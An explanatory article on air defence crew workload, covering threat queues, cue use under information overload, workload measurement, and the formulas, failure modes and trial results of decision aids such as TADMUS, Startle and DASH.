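The figure of a million overstates the difficulty of a case this small. A computer can check a million options quickly, and a crew needs only a good option, not the best one. If every launcher had unlimited interceptors and could fire them all at once, the crew could choose the best launcher for each threat separately, which would take 40 comparisons. The choices affect one another because interceptors are limited. An interceptor fired at the first threat is no longer available for the eleventh, which may not be on the screen yet.

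Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, work out this trade-off between threats that get through and interceptors used. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, a threat has a 9 per cent chance of surviving two fired at once. The crew could instead fire one, look at the result and fire the second only after a miss. The threat's chance of getting through would still be 9 per cent, but the crew would use an average of 1.3 interceptors per threat instead of 2, or about 39 instead of 60 against 30 threats.

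This tactic, which Atkinson and Kress call shoot-look-shoot, requires time to check whether the first interceptor hit before firing the second. A crew with time for only one attempt has to fire both together or accept a greater risk, and firing both can leave it short of interceptors later. The calculation also assumes that the crew never mistakes a miss for a kill.

Interceptors are scarce and expensive. Atkinson and Kress put the price at $2 million to $10 million each, and report that the United States spent over $1 billion on missile-defence munitions in 2023 and 2024, a period that included the Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea.

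### Why mixed raids are harder to sort

The crew can treat all the targets alike in a raid of ten drones, but the deadlines differ when a raid combines drones, cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. If the ballistic missile appears after ten drones and the operator takes tracks in order, nobody looks at it for two and a half minutes. Taking it first avoids this delay, but only if somebody has already recognised what it is. The operator also has to interrupt the current judgement and return to it later.

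Recognising the type of threat can be difficult. Russia's raid of 19–20 November included decoys, which are not useful targets for interceptors, and 123 jet-powered drones. Jet-powered drones fly faster than older propeller-driven ones, so speed is less help in telling a drone from a cruise missile.

Each type of threat also usually needs its own interceptor. In Israel, for example, Arrow is for ballistic missiles and Iron Dome is for rockets. This reduces the number of possible assignments. If three of the ten threats are ballistic missiles and only one of the four launchers can hit them, there are 4⁷, or 16,384, options instead of a million. But a wrong choice is more serious, because if that launcher fires at drones, it may have nothing left for the ballistic missiles, and replacement interceptors may take a long time to arrive. Ara's *948 drones and 34 missiles* (2026) reported that the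 Middle East war had made Patriot missiles harder for Ukraine to replace.

A raid of one type can be harder to survive than a mixed one. In the November raid, Ukraine reported stopping 79 of 84 cruise missiles and 380 of 404 drones, about 94 per cent of each, but only three of up to 20 ballistic missiles. Five hundred ballistic missiles would surely have done far more damage than the five hundred mixed weapons Russia sent. Iran attacked Israel with about 300 drones and missiles in April 2024 and with about 200 faster missiles in October. The second attack was smaller but left less time for each decision. If different crews with different weapons handle each type of threat, a mixed raid also spreads the work among them, while a single crew has to deal with the whole of a one-type raid.

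A defender facing only drones can use one set of weapons and rules. Russia reported 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). That is more than twice the number of weapons in Russia's mixed raid a few days later, but the drones required crews to make fewer kinds of decision.

### Friendly aircraft take time too

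A crew has to identify a friendly aircraft before ignoring it. Suppose one friendly aircraft a minute joins the original queue of one track every 20 seconds. The operator now has four tracks a minute, which fill the whole minute at 15 seconds each. The queue keeps growing because the operator has no spare time to catch up after a cluster of arrivals. A working IFF transponder largely removes this problem. If the friendly aircraft answers and the operator can dismiss it in 2 seconds, the operator is busy 78 per cent of the time.

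Friendly aircraft also make a quick guess more dangerous. When only enemy drones are in the sky, a crew can fire at anything that moves and, at worst, waste an interceptor. Defenders sometimes clear the sky partly for this reason. Yeni Şafak's *Russia says record 1,214 Ukrainian drones struck 20 regions overnight* reports that Russia restricted flights at three Moscow airports and in 18 other cities during the raid, and that two airliners from Istanbul turned back. The stated reason was flight safety, but the restrictions also reduce the number of tracks crews have to identify.

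Even when airports are closed, the defender's own military aircraft may still be in the air. When Russia attacked Ukraine on the night of 25–26 November 2026, the defence included aircraft, missile units, jamming units, drone units and mobile fire groups, according to UNN's *Russian Federation attacked Ukraine with ballistic missiles; 87 of 113 drones neutralized* (2026). A missile crew in that situation may have friendly jets, friendly drones and enemy drones on the same screen, and could fire on the wrong one. During Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in apparent friendly fire, according to a US Central Command statement reported in NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*.

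### Running out of attention or running out of hardware

An attack saturates a defence when it involves more simultaneous threats than the defence can process or engage in time. Human saturation occurs when the operator cannot attend to any more threats, even though loaded launchers are still available. Hardware saturation occurs when the radar cannot follow or support any more engagements, every launcher is busy, or no interceptors are left.

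*Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2022) illustrates the difference, although it covers only hardware. In its model, each ship is a queue, and a missile gets through if it would have to wait longer than its flight time. In one experiment, every ship has seven fire units, each taking a minute on average to deal with a missile, so the ship can handle seven missiles a minute. Without cooperation between ships, each ship faces between 6 and 7.5 missiles a minute, which is close to its limit.

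If an operator must also approve each shot, and each approval takes 15 seconds, the fire units can engage only four missiles a minute, and on average three of the seven units stand idle. This is human saturation, and more launchers would not help. If the operator needs only 5 seconds, approvals can reach 12 a minute, and the seven fire units become the limit. Saving more of the operator's time would not raise the firing rate further. The ship would also use up its interceptors faster. At one interceptor per missile, a stock of 70 lasts 17.5 minutes at four shots a minute and 10 minutes at seven.

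Published results of real raids rarely show which limit the defence reached, and the size of a raid is a poor guide. In the raid that ended on 20 November, Russia sent 404 drones, and Ukraine stopped 83 per cent of the 123 jet-powered ones and 99 per cent of the other 281. On 26 November, Russia sent only 113 drones, but Ukraine stopped 68 per cent of the 76 jet-powered ones and 95 per cent of the rest. If numbers alone had overwhelmed the crews, Ukraine should have stopped a larger share of the drones in the smaller raid. The drones' routes, the weather or the interceptors available nearby may have mattered more. Ukraine issued both counts while drones were still in the air, so the final results may differ.

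The low success rate against ballistic missiles in November looks more like a hardware problem, because few of Ukraine's weapons can hit them. To confirm this, an investigator would need a log of when each track appeared, when the crew gave the order to fire, and when a suitable launcher was loaded and free. If the launcher was ready before the order came, the delay was in the decision or in the rules the crew had to follow; otherwise, it was in the hardware.

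## What information overload does to operators

Operators spend less time on each track when more are waiting, mostly by checking less. The simple queueing model leaves this out because it assumes that the time per track doesn't depend on how many are waiting. A task's workload is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that it demands. Working memory is the few things a person can keep in mind while using them. When the demand exceeds what the operator has, part of the job goes undone, and the operator may not notice which part.

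### Why hurrying costs accuracy

Quick judgements tend to be wrong more often than slow ones, because a person who stops early has seen less evidence. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to check one cue, each cue points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the cues are independent. An operator who follows the majority is right 70 per cent of the time after one cue, 78 per cent after three and 84 per cent after five. The next table applies these figures to ten tracks that appear at once and leave 69 seconds to decide.

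| Cues checked per track | Time per track | Judged correctly, on average | Judged wrongly, on average | Not judged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 s | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 s | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 s | 3.3 | 0.7 | 6 |

One quick look at each of the ten tracks is the best of these choices if all of them are probably missiles, because a missile that nobody judges gets through anyway. It is the worst choice if most of them are probably airliners, because on a system that needs the crew's consent to fire, an airliner that nobody judges flies on unharmed.

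The table probably exaggerates the harm done by hurrying. Real cues overlap, and a sensible operator starts with the most informative one, so the fourth and fifth cues add less than they do in the table.

Having more options also slows a choice. Hick's law, named after the British psychologist William Hick, gives the average time to choose among n equally likely options:

choice time = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

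Here a is the time it takes to see the signal and move a hand, and b is the time added whenever n + 1 doubles. If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, choosing among 3 options takes 0.5 seconds, among 7 takes 0.65 and among 15 takes 0.8.

Differences that small hardly matter even in a 7-second window. The law comes from experiments in which people press a key when a light comes on, and practice weakens the effect. An officer choosing between a radio warning, a radar lock and a missile has to think about what each would lead to, which takes much longer. If each doubling added 2 seconds, going from 3 options to 15 would add 4 seconds, more than half the window.

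### Which cues officers check

What an operator leaves out depends on the order in which he or she looks at things. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise several studies of US Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence jobs on Aegis ships. The studies identified 18 cues, but participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them on any one aircraft. Six cues carried the most weight:

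1. the country the aircraft probably came from
2. its IFF response
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. how close it was to a civil air route
6. its radar emissions

The ranking of the factors is not settled. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* cites earlier work by Liebhaber and Smith that found 22 factors, with course and speed among the most important. Origin, IFF, intelligence, altitude and emissions appear on both lists.

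Participants began by guessing the type of aircraft, such as an airliner. Each type had a set of relevant cues and a normal range for each cue, which Liebhaber and Feher call a template. The threat rating stayed low if the aircraft behaved as the template predicted, and rose as the fit got worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating of an aircraft near a coast, while 500 knots added 1.8. Airliners cruise at a little under 500 knots, so an airliner flying normally can receive much of that increase.

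When a cue did not fit the template, participants kept the template, and in about 36 per cent of such cases they offered a reason for the odd reading. For instance, an officer who has taken a track for an airliner might attribute an unusually low altitude to an approach to a nearby airport. A single conflicting cue could still change the threat rating if it was one of the top six cues, and it had more influence than the overall pattern of the data.

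Liebhaber and Feher built these findings into a model that checks the six main cues first and goes on to the others only if something is unexpected. Puzzling tracks therefore take longer to check, so a busy crew has the most trouble finding time for the tracks that most need a careful look. At 3 seconds per cue, an aircraft that fits its template takes 18 seconds, and one that needs 13 cues takes 39. In 69 seconds an operator could deal with three ordinary tracks, or with one puzzling track and one ordinary one.

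Cutting the sequence of cues short is also riskier for some aircraft than for others. If an airliner with a faulty transponder has left an airport in a hostile country, the first two cues both count against it. Altitude and air route, which might clear it, come fourth and fifth, so an officer who stops after two cues sees only the evidence for an attack.

The model's threat ratings agreed fairly well with those of 17 experienced participants, but the correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in their ratings unexplained. The reported significance level of 0.022 corresponds to about ten data points, so the comparison probably covered only about ten tracks.

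The order in which information arrives can also affect operators' decisions. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot officers on simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified the aircraft differently and took different action against it. Liebhaber and Feher cite a similar result for Navy officers. In a real engagement, the order depends partly on chance, such as which sensor reports first.

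Liebhaber and Feher report no test of these habits under time pressure. It is reasonable to infer that a hurried officer would stop after the first few cues, but this inference is based on the order in which unhurried officers looked at them.

### What goes missing under load

The best descriptions of overloaded crews come from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that the US Navy began after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the mistakes that experienced Navy teams made in simulated air defence near a coast. The scenarios were deliberately crowded and ambiguous.

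Information overload first narrows an operator's attention. A person can think consciously about only one thing at a time, so an aircraft flying straight at the ship can take up all of an officer's attention while others go unwatched. Stress also reduces the number of cues the officer takes in about the aircraft being watched. In one case, a team had done nothing about two contacts that had come within the distance at which the rules required action.

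Memory is the next limit. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that a decision maker with full data would use about twelve items to judge one contact. Ten contacts would mean 120 items, many of them changing, but people can hold only a handful of unrelated items in working memory. The officers forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft and how it had responded. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers also confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and attributed one track's actions to another.

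An officer who cannot keep the details in mind is likely to fall back on the first interpretation. Morrison and colleagues found that some officers kept their initial threat assessment through the whole scenario regardless of new information. This fits how officers normally assess a situation. In an analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite, 87 per cent of the information exchanges used for assessment involved matching the situation to something familiar, and only 12 per cent involved constructing a new explanation. Matching is fast and usually right, but an overloaded officer has no attention left to check whether the match still holds.

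Overloaded officers gave orders without specifying which weapon to use or which contact to engage, so somebody had to ask. Morrison and colleagues recorded eight expert teams in four scenarios each and classed about 20 per cent of their messages as clarification. Some clarification is healthy, since a crew that never queried a track number would eventually act on the wrong one, but every query occupies two people's attention. The tactical action officer, who usually approves the shots, was involved in about three quarters of all messages, exchanging about 40 per cent with the captain and another 35 per cent with the rest of the team.

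Most of the errors that Hutchins and colleagues documented were omissions. Teams did not warn an aircraft, did not notice a change in its course, or did not defend the ship when an aircraft had come close enough to fire. In a separate group of errors, which came from losing track of the situation, 55 per cent were wrong actions. Most of these were minor, such as warning an aircraft that was still in its own country's airspace. Two errors, or 3 per cent of the group, were wrongful engagements, both of Mirage F-1 fighters. The researchers counted them as errors because the teams had skipped identification or warnings, not necessarily because the aircraft were harmless.

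These crews erred mainly by doing too little. The peacekeeping scenarios may have encouraged this, because commanders in peacekeeping have good reason to hold fire. A crew that expects a missile attack might instead do too much.

Hutchins and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to limited attention and working memory. The displays also contributed. They showed an aircraft's current altitude as a number, so an officer had to remember the previous reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

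### Experiments that add tracks

In *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, Fox, Stephenson and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of tracks by giving the same 29 volunteers more tracks on a simplified Aegis-like display and changing little else. In each 13-minute run, two, four or six hostile tracks moved around the screen, either alone or among 498 to 994 friendly ones.

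In the location task, participants pressed a button whenever a hostile track entered an empty quarter of the screen or the last hostile track left a quarter. In the disappearance task, they pressed a foot pedal when a hostile track vanished for a few seconds, as it might under radar jamming, and again when it returned. They practised each task separately and then did both together.

| | Location task: correct | Location task: average response | Disappearance task: correct | Disappearance task: average response |
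|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hostile tracks | 92.3% | 0.80 s | 96.5% | 0.85 s |
| 4 hostile tracks | 85.5% | 0.98 s | 89.5% | 0.91 s |
| 6 hostile tracks | 79.3% | 1.02 s | 78.3% | 0.92 s |
| Without friendly tracks | 88.0% | 0.72 s | 96.3% | 0.84 s |
| With friendly tracks | 83.2% | 1.14 s | 79.7% | 0.96 s |

In the disappearance task, increasing the number of hostile tracks from two to six raised the error rate from 3.5 to 21.7 per cent but slowed the average response by less than a tenth of a second. A supervisor who watched only response times would have thought the operators were coping.

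The friendly tracks also impaired performance, although participants could tell them apart by shape, colour, size and speed and had orders to ignore them. In the location task, they markedly reduced efficiency only when participants had to follow more than two hostile tracks. A crew might therefore cope with a busy sky until a few real threats appear.

Two features of the design make the numbers harder to interpret. The displays with more hostile tracks also had more friendly ones, so part of the apparent effect of six hostile tracks may be due to clutter. Participants also did all the runs without friendly tracks first, so tiredness could have exaggerated the effect of the friendly tracks, and practice could have hidden some of it.

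People can supervise many more objects if software handles most of the tasks. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, an older draft chapter by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain on controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Groups of 13 or 14 people each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with new targets appearing every two or four minutes. At both rates, performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan note that air traffic control studies also found a decline beyond 16 aircraft.

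The number of tracks a crew can handle depends on how much work each one requires, so 16 is not a general human limit. The Tomahawk experiment tested only three numbers of missiles, and performance could have begun to fall anywhere between 12 and 16. In Fox and colleagues' tasks, which required constant watching, accuracy was already lower with four tracks than with two.

Cummings and colleagues present the Tomahawk result as an example of the Yerkes-Dodson law, an upside-down U in which performance is best at moderate workload and poor at either extreme. The data support only the right-hand side of that curve, where people do worse with too much to do, because the experiment had no condition with too little. The law is also of limited practical use because nobody can say in advance where the peak lies. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that it shifts with the task, level of automation,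 pace, training and experience.

### Measuring workload

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people how demanding they found a task. NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also compare these scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The scales they choose more often count for more in the final score.

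The questionnaire is cheap and does not interfere with the work, but operators usually fill it in afterwards and give one answer for the whole period, so a few minutes of overload in a mostly quiet hour can fail to show up in the rating. Operators may also rate their workload as low because they never noticed the tracks they missed.

A secondary task measures spare attention more directly. The operator responds to something simple, such as a tone, while doing the main job, and slower responses suggest that the main job is taking up more attention. Fox and colleagues told participants to treat their two tasks as equally important, but their results still show why this method is useful. Doing both tasks together slowed location responses by only 9 per cent, from 0.89 to 0.97 seconds, but slowed responses to disappearances by 54 per cent, from 0.70 to 1.08 seconds, so location scores alone would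 have missed most of the strain. However, a secondary task adds to the workload it is supposed to measure, and no commander would want one running during a real attack.

Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, can track workload from moment to moment without asking the operator anything. But fear and physical effort also raise the heart rate, and lighting also changes pupil size. Cummings and colleagues warned that the readings were noisy and varied greatly between people, and judged the technology of the time unfit for operational use.

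None of these measures shows whether the operator has what psychologists call situation awareness, which means noticing what is in the sky, understanding it and anticipating what it will do next. Researchers can test it by freezing a simulation and asking the operator where the tracks are. Critics cited by Cummings and colleagues suspect that the interruption disturbs the work and that people behave differently when they expect questions. Asking operators to rate their own awareness avoids the interruption but reveals more about how they judge themselves than about what they know.

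### Quiet watches and tired crews

Air defence crews spend most of their time waiting. There were nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an average of one every 80 hours. Even if a single battery had faced all nine, an average of more than six 12-hour watches would have passed between attacks.

People are bad at watching for rare events. To study this problem among radar operators during the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour than during it. Part of the decline in such tasks comes from expectation. An operator who has seen nothing for a long time expects to see nothing, wants stronger evidence before reporting an attack, and so misses more attacks.

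Automation increases the time operators spend waiting. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how air defence operators have gone from controlling the system manually to supervising its automation. It identifies loss of situation awareness and decay of skill as the two main problems with supervising. An operator who seldom identifies aircraft by hand gets little practice at it, but still has to do it in the unusual cases that the software cannot handle.

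Such an operator is unprepared for sudden demand. Cummings and colleagues point out that the operator first has to work out what is going on, just when information is arriving fastest. If this takes 10 seconds, an operator facing a subsonic sea-skimming missile has 59 seconds left. A supersonic one leaves only 7 seconds in total, which would run out before the operator had understood the situation.

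A night watch can cause fatigue as well as boredom. The Russian raid on Ukraine of 19–20 November 2026 lasted more than 16 hours. Tired people respond more slowly on average, but their occasional lapses, when they do not respond at all for several seconds, are more dangerous. A 5-second lapse takes up 7 per cent of a 69-second window and 71 per cent of a 7-second one. Changing crews during a raid brings in rested operators, but they have not seen what each track has been doing.

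### From volunteers to trained crews

Fox and colleagues recruited participants at a university and from a volunteer panel at an Air Force base. The participants had only a few hours of practice and no reward for a good score. Trained operators can keep more aircraft in mind because they can recognise a flight profile as a single familiar pattern, where a beginner sees a separate speed, height and course. But the participants had an easier job than a real crew, because every hostile track was a large red circle and they never had to decide whether it was hostile. The experiment's error rates could therefore be higher or lower than a real crew's.

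The kinds of failure generalise better than the percentages. The order in which Patriot officers received information affected their judgements despite their training. Experienced Navy teams overlooked contacts and forgot what they had done, much as theories of limited attention predict. Training probably helps more with routine tracks, where practice makes the response nearly automatic, than with ambiguous ones, which have no standard response to practise.

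Studies of trained crews have weaknesses too. Eight teams is a small sample, and researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the results cannot show how often crews make such mistakes at sea. Researchers could test this better by putting the same crews at their own consoles with 5, 10 and 20 tracks, in random order, and recording which cues they checked each time.

A simulator also leaves out the fear of being hit. Morrison and colleagues report that congressional investigators in the Vincennes case thought emotional stress might have contributed to the mistake.

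## What a decision aid does, and whether one is needed

Software does not lose details the way overloaded officers do, and it can do calculations they don't have time for. A decision aid uses both abilities to produce an identity, a ranking or a proposed shot.

### From sensor reports to a threat score

The aid first has to work out which sensor reports belong to the same object. Suppose one radar puts an aircraft 40.0 kilometres away with a typical error of 100 metres, and another puts it at 40.3 kilometres with a typical error of 200 metres. If both radars are detecting the same aircraft, their reports should typically differ by √(100² + 200²), or about 224 metres. A gap of 300 metres is not unusual, so the software merges the reports. It weights each report by one over the square of its error, so the more accurate radar gets 80 per cent of the weight. The merged position is 40.06 kilometres,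 with a typical error of about 89 metres, which is smaller than either radar's own error.

The next task is to identify the track. One common method starts with the odds that any track is hostile, then multiplies them by how much more often each cue occurs among hostile aircraft than among harmless ones. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 100. If 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of harmless ones fail to answer IFF, a failure to answer multiplies the odds by 19. If 80 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of harmless ones fly outside the corridors, being outside multiplies the odds by 8. An aircraft that does both then has odds of 1.52 to 1, or a 60 per cent chance of being hostile.

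That multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent, but an electrical failure can both disable a friendly jet's transponder and lead its pilot to leave the corridor for the shortest route home. If half of all harmless aircraft with silent transponders also leave the corridor, the second cue multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 23 per cent. An aid that treated the cues as independent would show 60 per cent, even if every sensor reading was correct.

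To decide which track comes first, the aid also needs to know how much harm each could do and how soon. A simple score is:

threat score = h × d / t

Here h is the probability that the track is hostile, d is the damage it would do on some agreed scale, and t is the time until it arrives.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability hostile (h) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Damage if it arrives (d) | 10 | 5 |
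| Expected damage (h × d) | 9 | 4 |
| Time to arrival (t) | 90 s | 30 s |
| Threat score | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Track 2 ranks first because it is close, although track 1 threatens more than twice the damage. Without t, the order reverses. Physics doesn't determine which score is right, so somebody has to choose, and the choice can determine the outcome. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) describes a simulation from a thesis by Daniel Edwards in which a ship with a laser weapon faces a swarm of drones. The ship won 66 per cent of 161 runs when it shot at the nearest drone first, and 89 per cent of 112 runs when it shot at the armed drone first. To shoot at the armed drone first, the defender has to know which one it is, and attackers add decoys to prevent that.

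### Two threats and three interceptors

Weapon assignment has a standard mathematical form. The aid looks for the plan that minimises the damage it expects to get through:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the expected damage from threat i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor j hits threat i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan assigns interceptor j to threat i and 0 otherwise. Each interceptor can go to only one threat. The product is the probability that every interceptor assigned to a threat misses it.

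Take the two tracks above, with values of 9 and 4, and three interceptors with these invented chances of a hit:

| Interceptor | Against track 1 | Against track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A hurried officer might send the best interceptor, A, at track 1, the more damaging threat, because it removes the most expected damage there. B then also does the most good against track 1, and C goes to track 2. The expected damage is 9 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.34.

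There are only eight ways to fire all three, and a computer can check them all at once. The best plan saves A for track 2, because neither of the others is much use there, and sends B and C at track 1. The expected damage is 9 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2, or 2.15. Each step of the officer's plan is sensible, but its expected damage is about 55 per cent higher.

However, the plan's quality depends on how accurate the hit probabilities are. Suppose track 1 is too fast for interceptor B to hit, but the software's inputs don't reflect this. The software still recommends the same plan and predicts 2.15, but the true figure is 5.30. With the correct input, it would have found a plan that leaves 4.04.

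The formula also ignores the harm of hitting a harmless aircraft. Track 2 has a 20 per cent chance of being harmless and interceptor A has an 80 per cent chance of hitting it, so the "best" plan carries a 16 per cent chance of destroying an innocent aircraft. If that harm is counted, firing at track 2 is worthwhile only if a wrongful kill scores less than 20 on the damage scale, since 0.2 × 20 equals the 4 points of damage that the shot is meant to prevent. Most people would score the loss of an airliner far above 20 if a missile strike scores 5, so counting the harm changes the plan. Crews usually deal with this by requiring a track to be labelled hostile before assignment begins, but the optimisation then does nothing to correct a wrong label.

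### How the methods fail

An aid rarely relies on a single technique. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School design study, splits an engagement into 17 decisions and proposes a method for each. The software would compare a new track with stored cases to spot an emerging threat, use decision theory to classify and rank targets, and issue orders automatically once a person had chosen an attack. Most of these methods are expert systems, in which people write the logic. The team expected machine learning to play a larger part in versions ten or more years away.

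| Method | Where an aid might use it | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical filtering | Merging reports into tracks | A misaligned radar turns one aircraft into two |
| Fixed rules | Identity, issuing orders | An unusual flight fits a rule written for something else |
| Optimisation | Assigning interceptors | A wrong hit probability produces a precise but poor plan |
| Machine learning | Recognising types of aircraft or drone | An unfamiliar object gets a familiar label |

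The last failure is particularly awkward because the aid may still report high confidence. Many classifiers divide a total of 100 per cent confidence among the types in their training data. If those types are airliners, fighters and cruise missiles, the software has to assign a new jet-powered drone to one of the three, and may label it a cruise missile with 95 per cent confidence. That figure reflects how much more the drone resembles a cruise missile than the other two types, not how likely it is to be one.

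Software with this kind of weakness can still score well in tests, and a high score can be little better than always predicting the most common result. In the drone-swarm work, three machine-learning methods predicted whether the ship would win. They were right in 79 to 97 per cent of the test runs in which the ship shot at the armed drone first. But the ship won 89 per cent of all such runs, so software that always predicted a win would have been right about 89 per cent of the time. When the ship shot at the nearest drone first, it won only 66 per cent of the time, and the methods were right in 77 to 86 per cent of test runs, which is better evidence that they had learned something.

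An enemy can cause failures deliberately, and Johnson's list of methods includes jamming, false data and takeover of the system. An attacker who knows the software's fixed rules can also deceive it, for example by flying slowly down a corridor where it treats slow traffic as civilian. Adding more software does not necessarily help, because two aids may give conflicting advice. Cruz and colleagues warn that one of them could then select the wrong action and let a threat through.

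Johnson proposes a safeguard she calls metacognition, in which software monitors its own uncertainty. When it encounters an unfamiliar situation, it alerts the operator and can hand control back. This is reasonable if the operator has a minute. But if only seven seconds remain to fire usefully at a supersonic sea-skimming missile, the software gives the hardest case to a person who has no time to work through it.

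### What trials have measured

The trial closest to a real crew's work came from TADMUS, the Navy programme that followed the Vincennes shootdown of 1988. Morrison and colleagues had eight expert teams play two scenarios with a prototype aid and two without it, in a balanced order. The aid was designed to automate very little. It plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, showed which responses the rules called for and when, and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track.

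With the aid, teams picked out significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in a scenario, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the aid were also more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats, and they issued about as many warnings as without it. The researchers' summary also reports fewer messages to clarify the situation, but their detailed results show no overall difference in those messages. The drop was in messages that passed on or linked sensor data.

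This is decent evidence that a better display helps experienced officers notice threats. It is much weaker evidence about whether the display prevents attacks on friendly forces or airliners, because the researchers published no count of wrongful engagements. Officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid such engagements, but that is their opinion, not a measured result. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) acknowledged in a later chapter on the same trial, *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, that significant work remained on designing such aids and training people to use them.

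The Naval Postgraduate School study has more dramatic numbers, and they need more care. Jones and colleagues simulated a single attacker in four set-ups, with 1,000 runs of each:

| Time available | Automation | Runs in which the defence won |
|---|---|---|
| 58.65 min | None | 100% |
| 9.72 min | Set by the risk of automating each step | 0% |
| 9.72 min | Raised on six steps | 100% |
| 1.51 min | Full | 83.5% |

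The team assumed the decision times rather than timing a crew. It divided the 58.65 minutes that a slow drone would need to arrive by 17, and used the result, about 3.45 minutes, as the time a person needs for each decision. For full automation, it divided the 1.51 minutes available against a hypersonic missile by 17, which gave about 5 seconds per decision. The simulated crew was therefore slower than the software because the drone was slower than the missile, and the success rates follow largely from these assumptions. The team also assumed that detection was certain and that every shot hit. It allowed only about 6 seconds in total for the sensors, the network and the weapon, which leaves out nearly all of an interceptor's flight.

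The pattern in the middle rows still holds. The team had first given each step as much automation as seemed safe, and kept people most involved in the riskiest steps, such as checking for friendly forces nearby and choosing the attack. That was too slow. The team then automated six steps further, including every one it had rated a moderate or high risk. If the safe steps are already automatic, more time can be saved only in the dangerous ones. The team recognised that its timings were guesses and recommended collecting real data.

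The Royal Navy took two decision aids, Startle and Sycoiea, to sea aboard the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster in May 2021, during the NATO exercise Formidable Shield off Scotland and Norway. Startle gives operators watching the air picture real-time alerts and recommendations, while Sycoiea evaluates threats and assigns weapons (Scott, *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'*). The targets in the exercise ranged from sea-skimmers flying at twice the speed of sound to ballistic missiles (Royal Navy, 2021).

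The exercise tested the software against a supersonic missile threat, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* credits it with improving early detection. Roke, which makes Startle, had promised less operator fatigue before the trial began. Both organisations have a stake in the product. The exercise showed that the software could run aboard warships while real missiles were flying. To show that it made crews faster or more accurate, someone would have to run comparable attacks with and without the software and publish the difference, as the TADMUS researchers did in their simulator.

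### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The largest recent figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams watched military crews at work, built tools to help them and then compared results.

In July, DASH 2 covered the choice of a weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did, and were about as accurate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance wing collected the data on operators. In September, DASH 3 covered whole courses of action, such as how to carry out an air strike or where to send aircraft whose base was damaged. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley,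 2026), the Air Force's own account, compares the best tool with the human crews.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time to produce options | about 16 min | about 8 s |
| DASH 2: options produced | 3 | 10 |
| DASH 3: time to produce options | about 19 min | under 1 min |
| DASH 3: options judged valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The times and counts for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the series and was interviewed for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. His ratio of ten options to three is far below the official "30 times more", but the two figures may count different things. Claude also said that not all of the machine's options were usable. In one type of error, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

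DASH 3 is weak evidence that the software had stopped overlooking clouds. In the exercise, 3 per cent of the best tool's options were invalid, against 52 per cent of the human ones, but the simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers fed in its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

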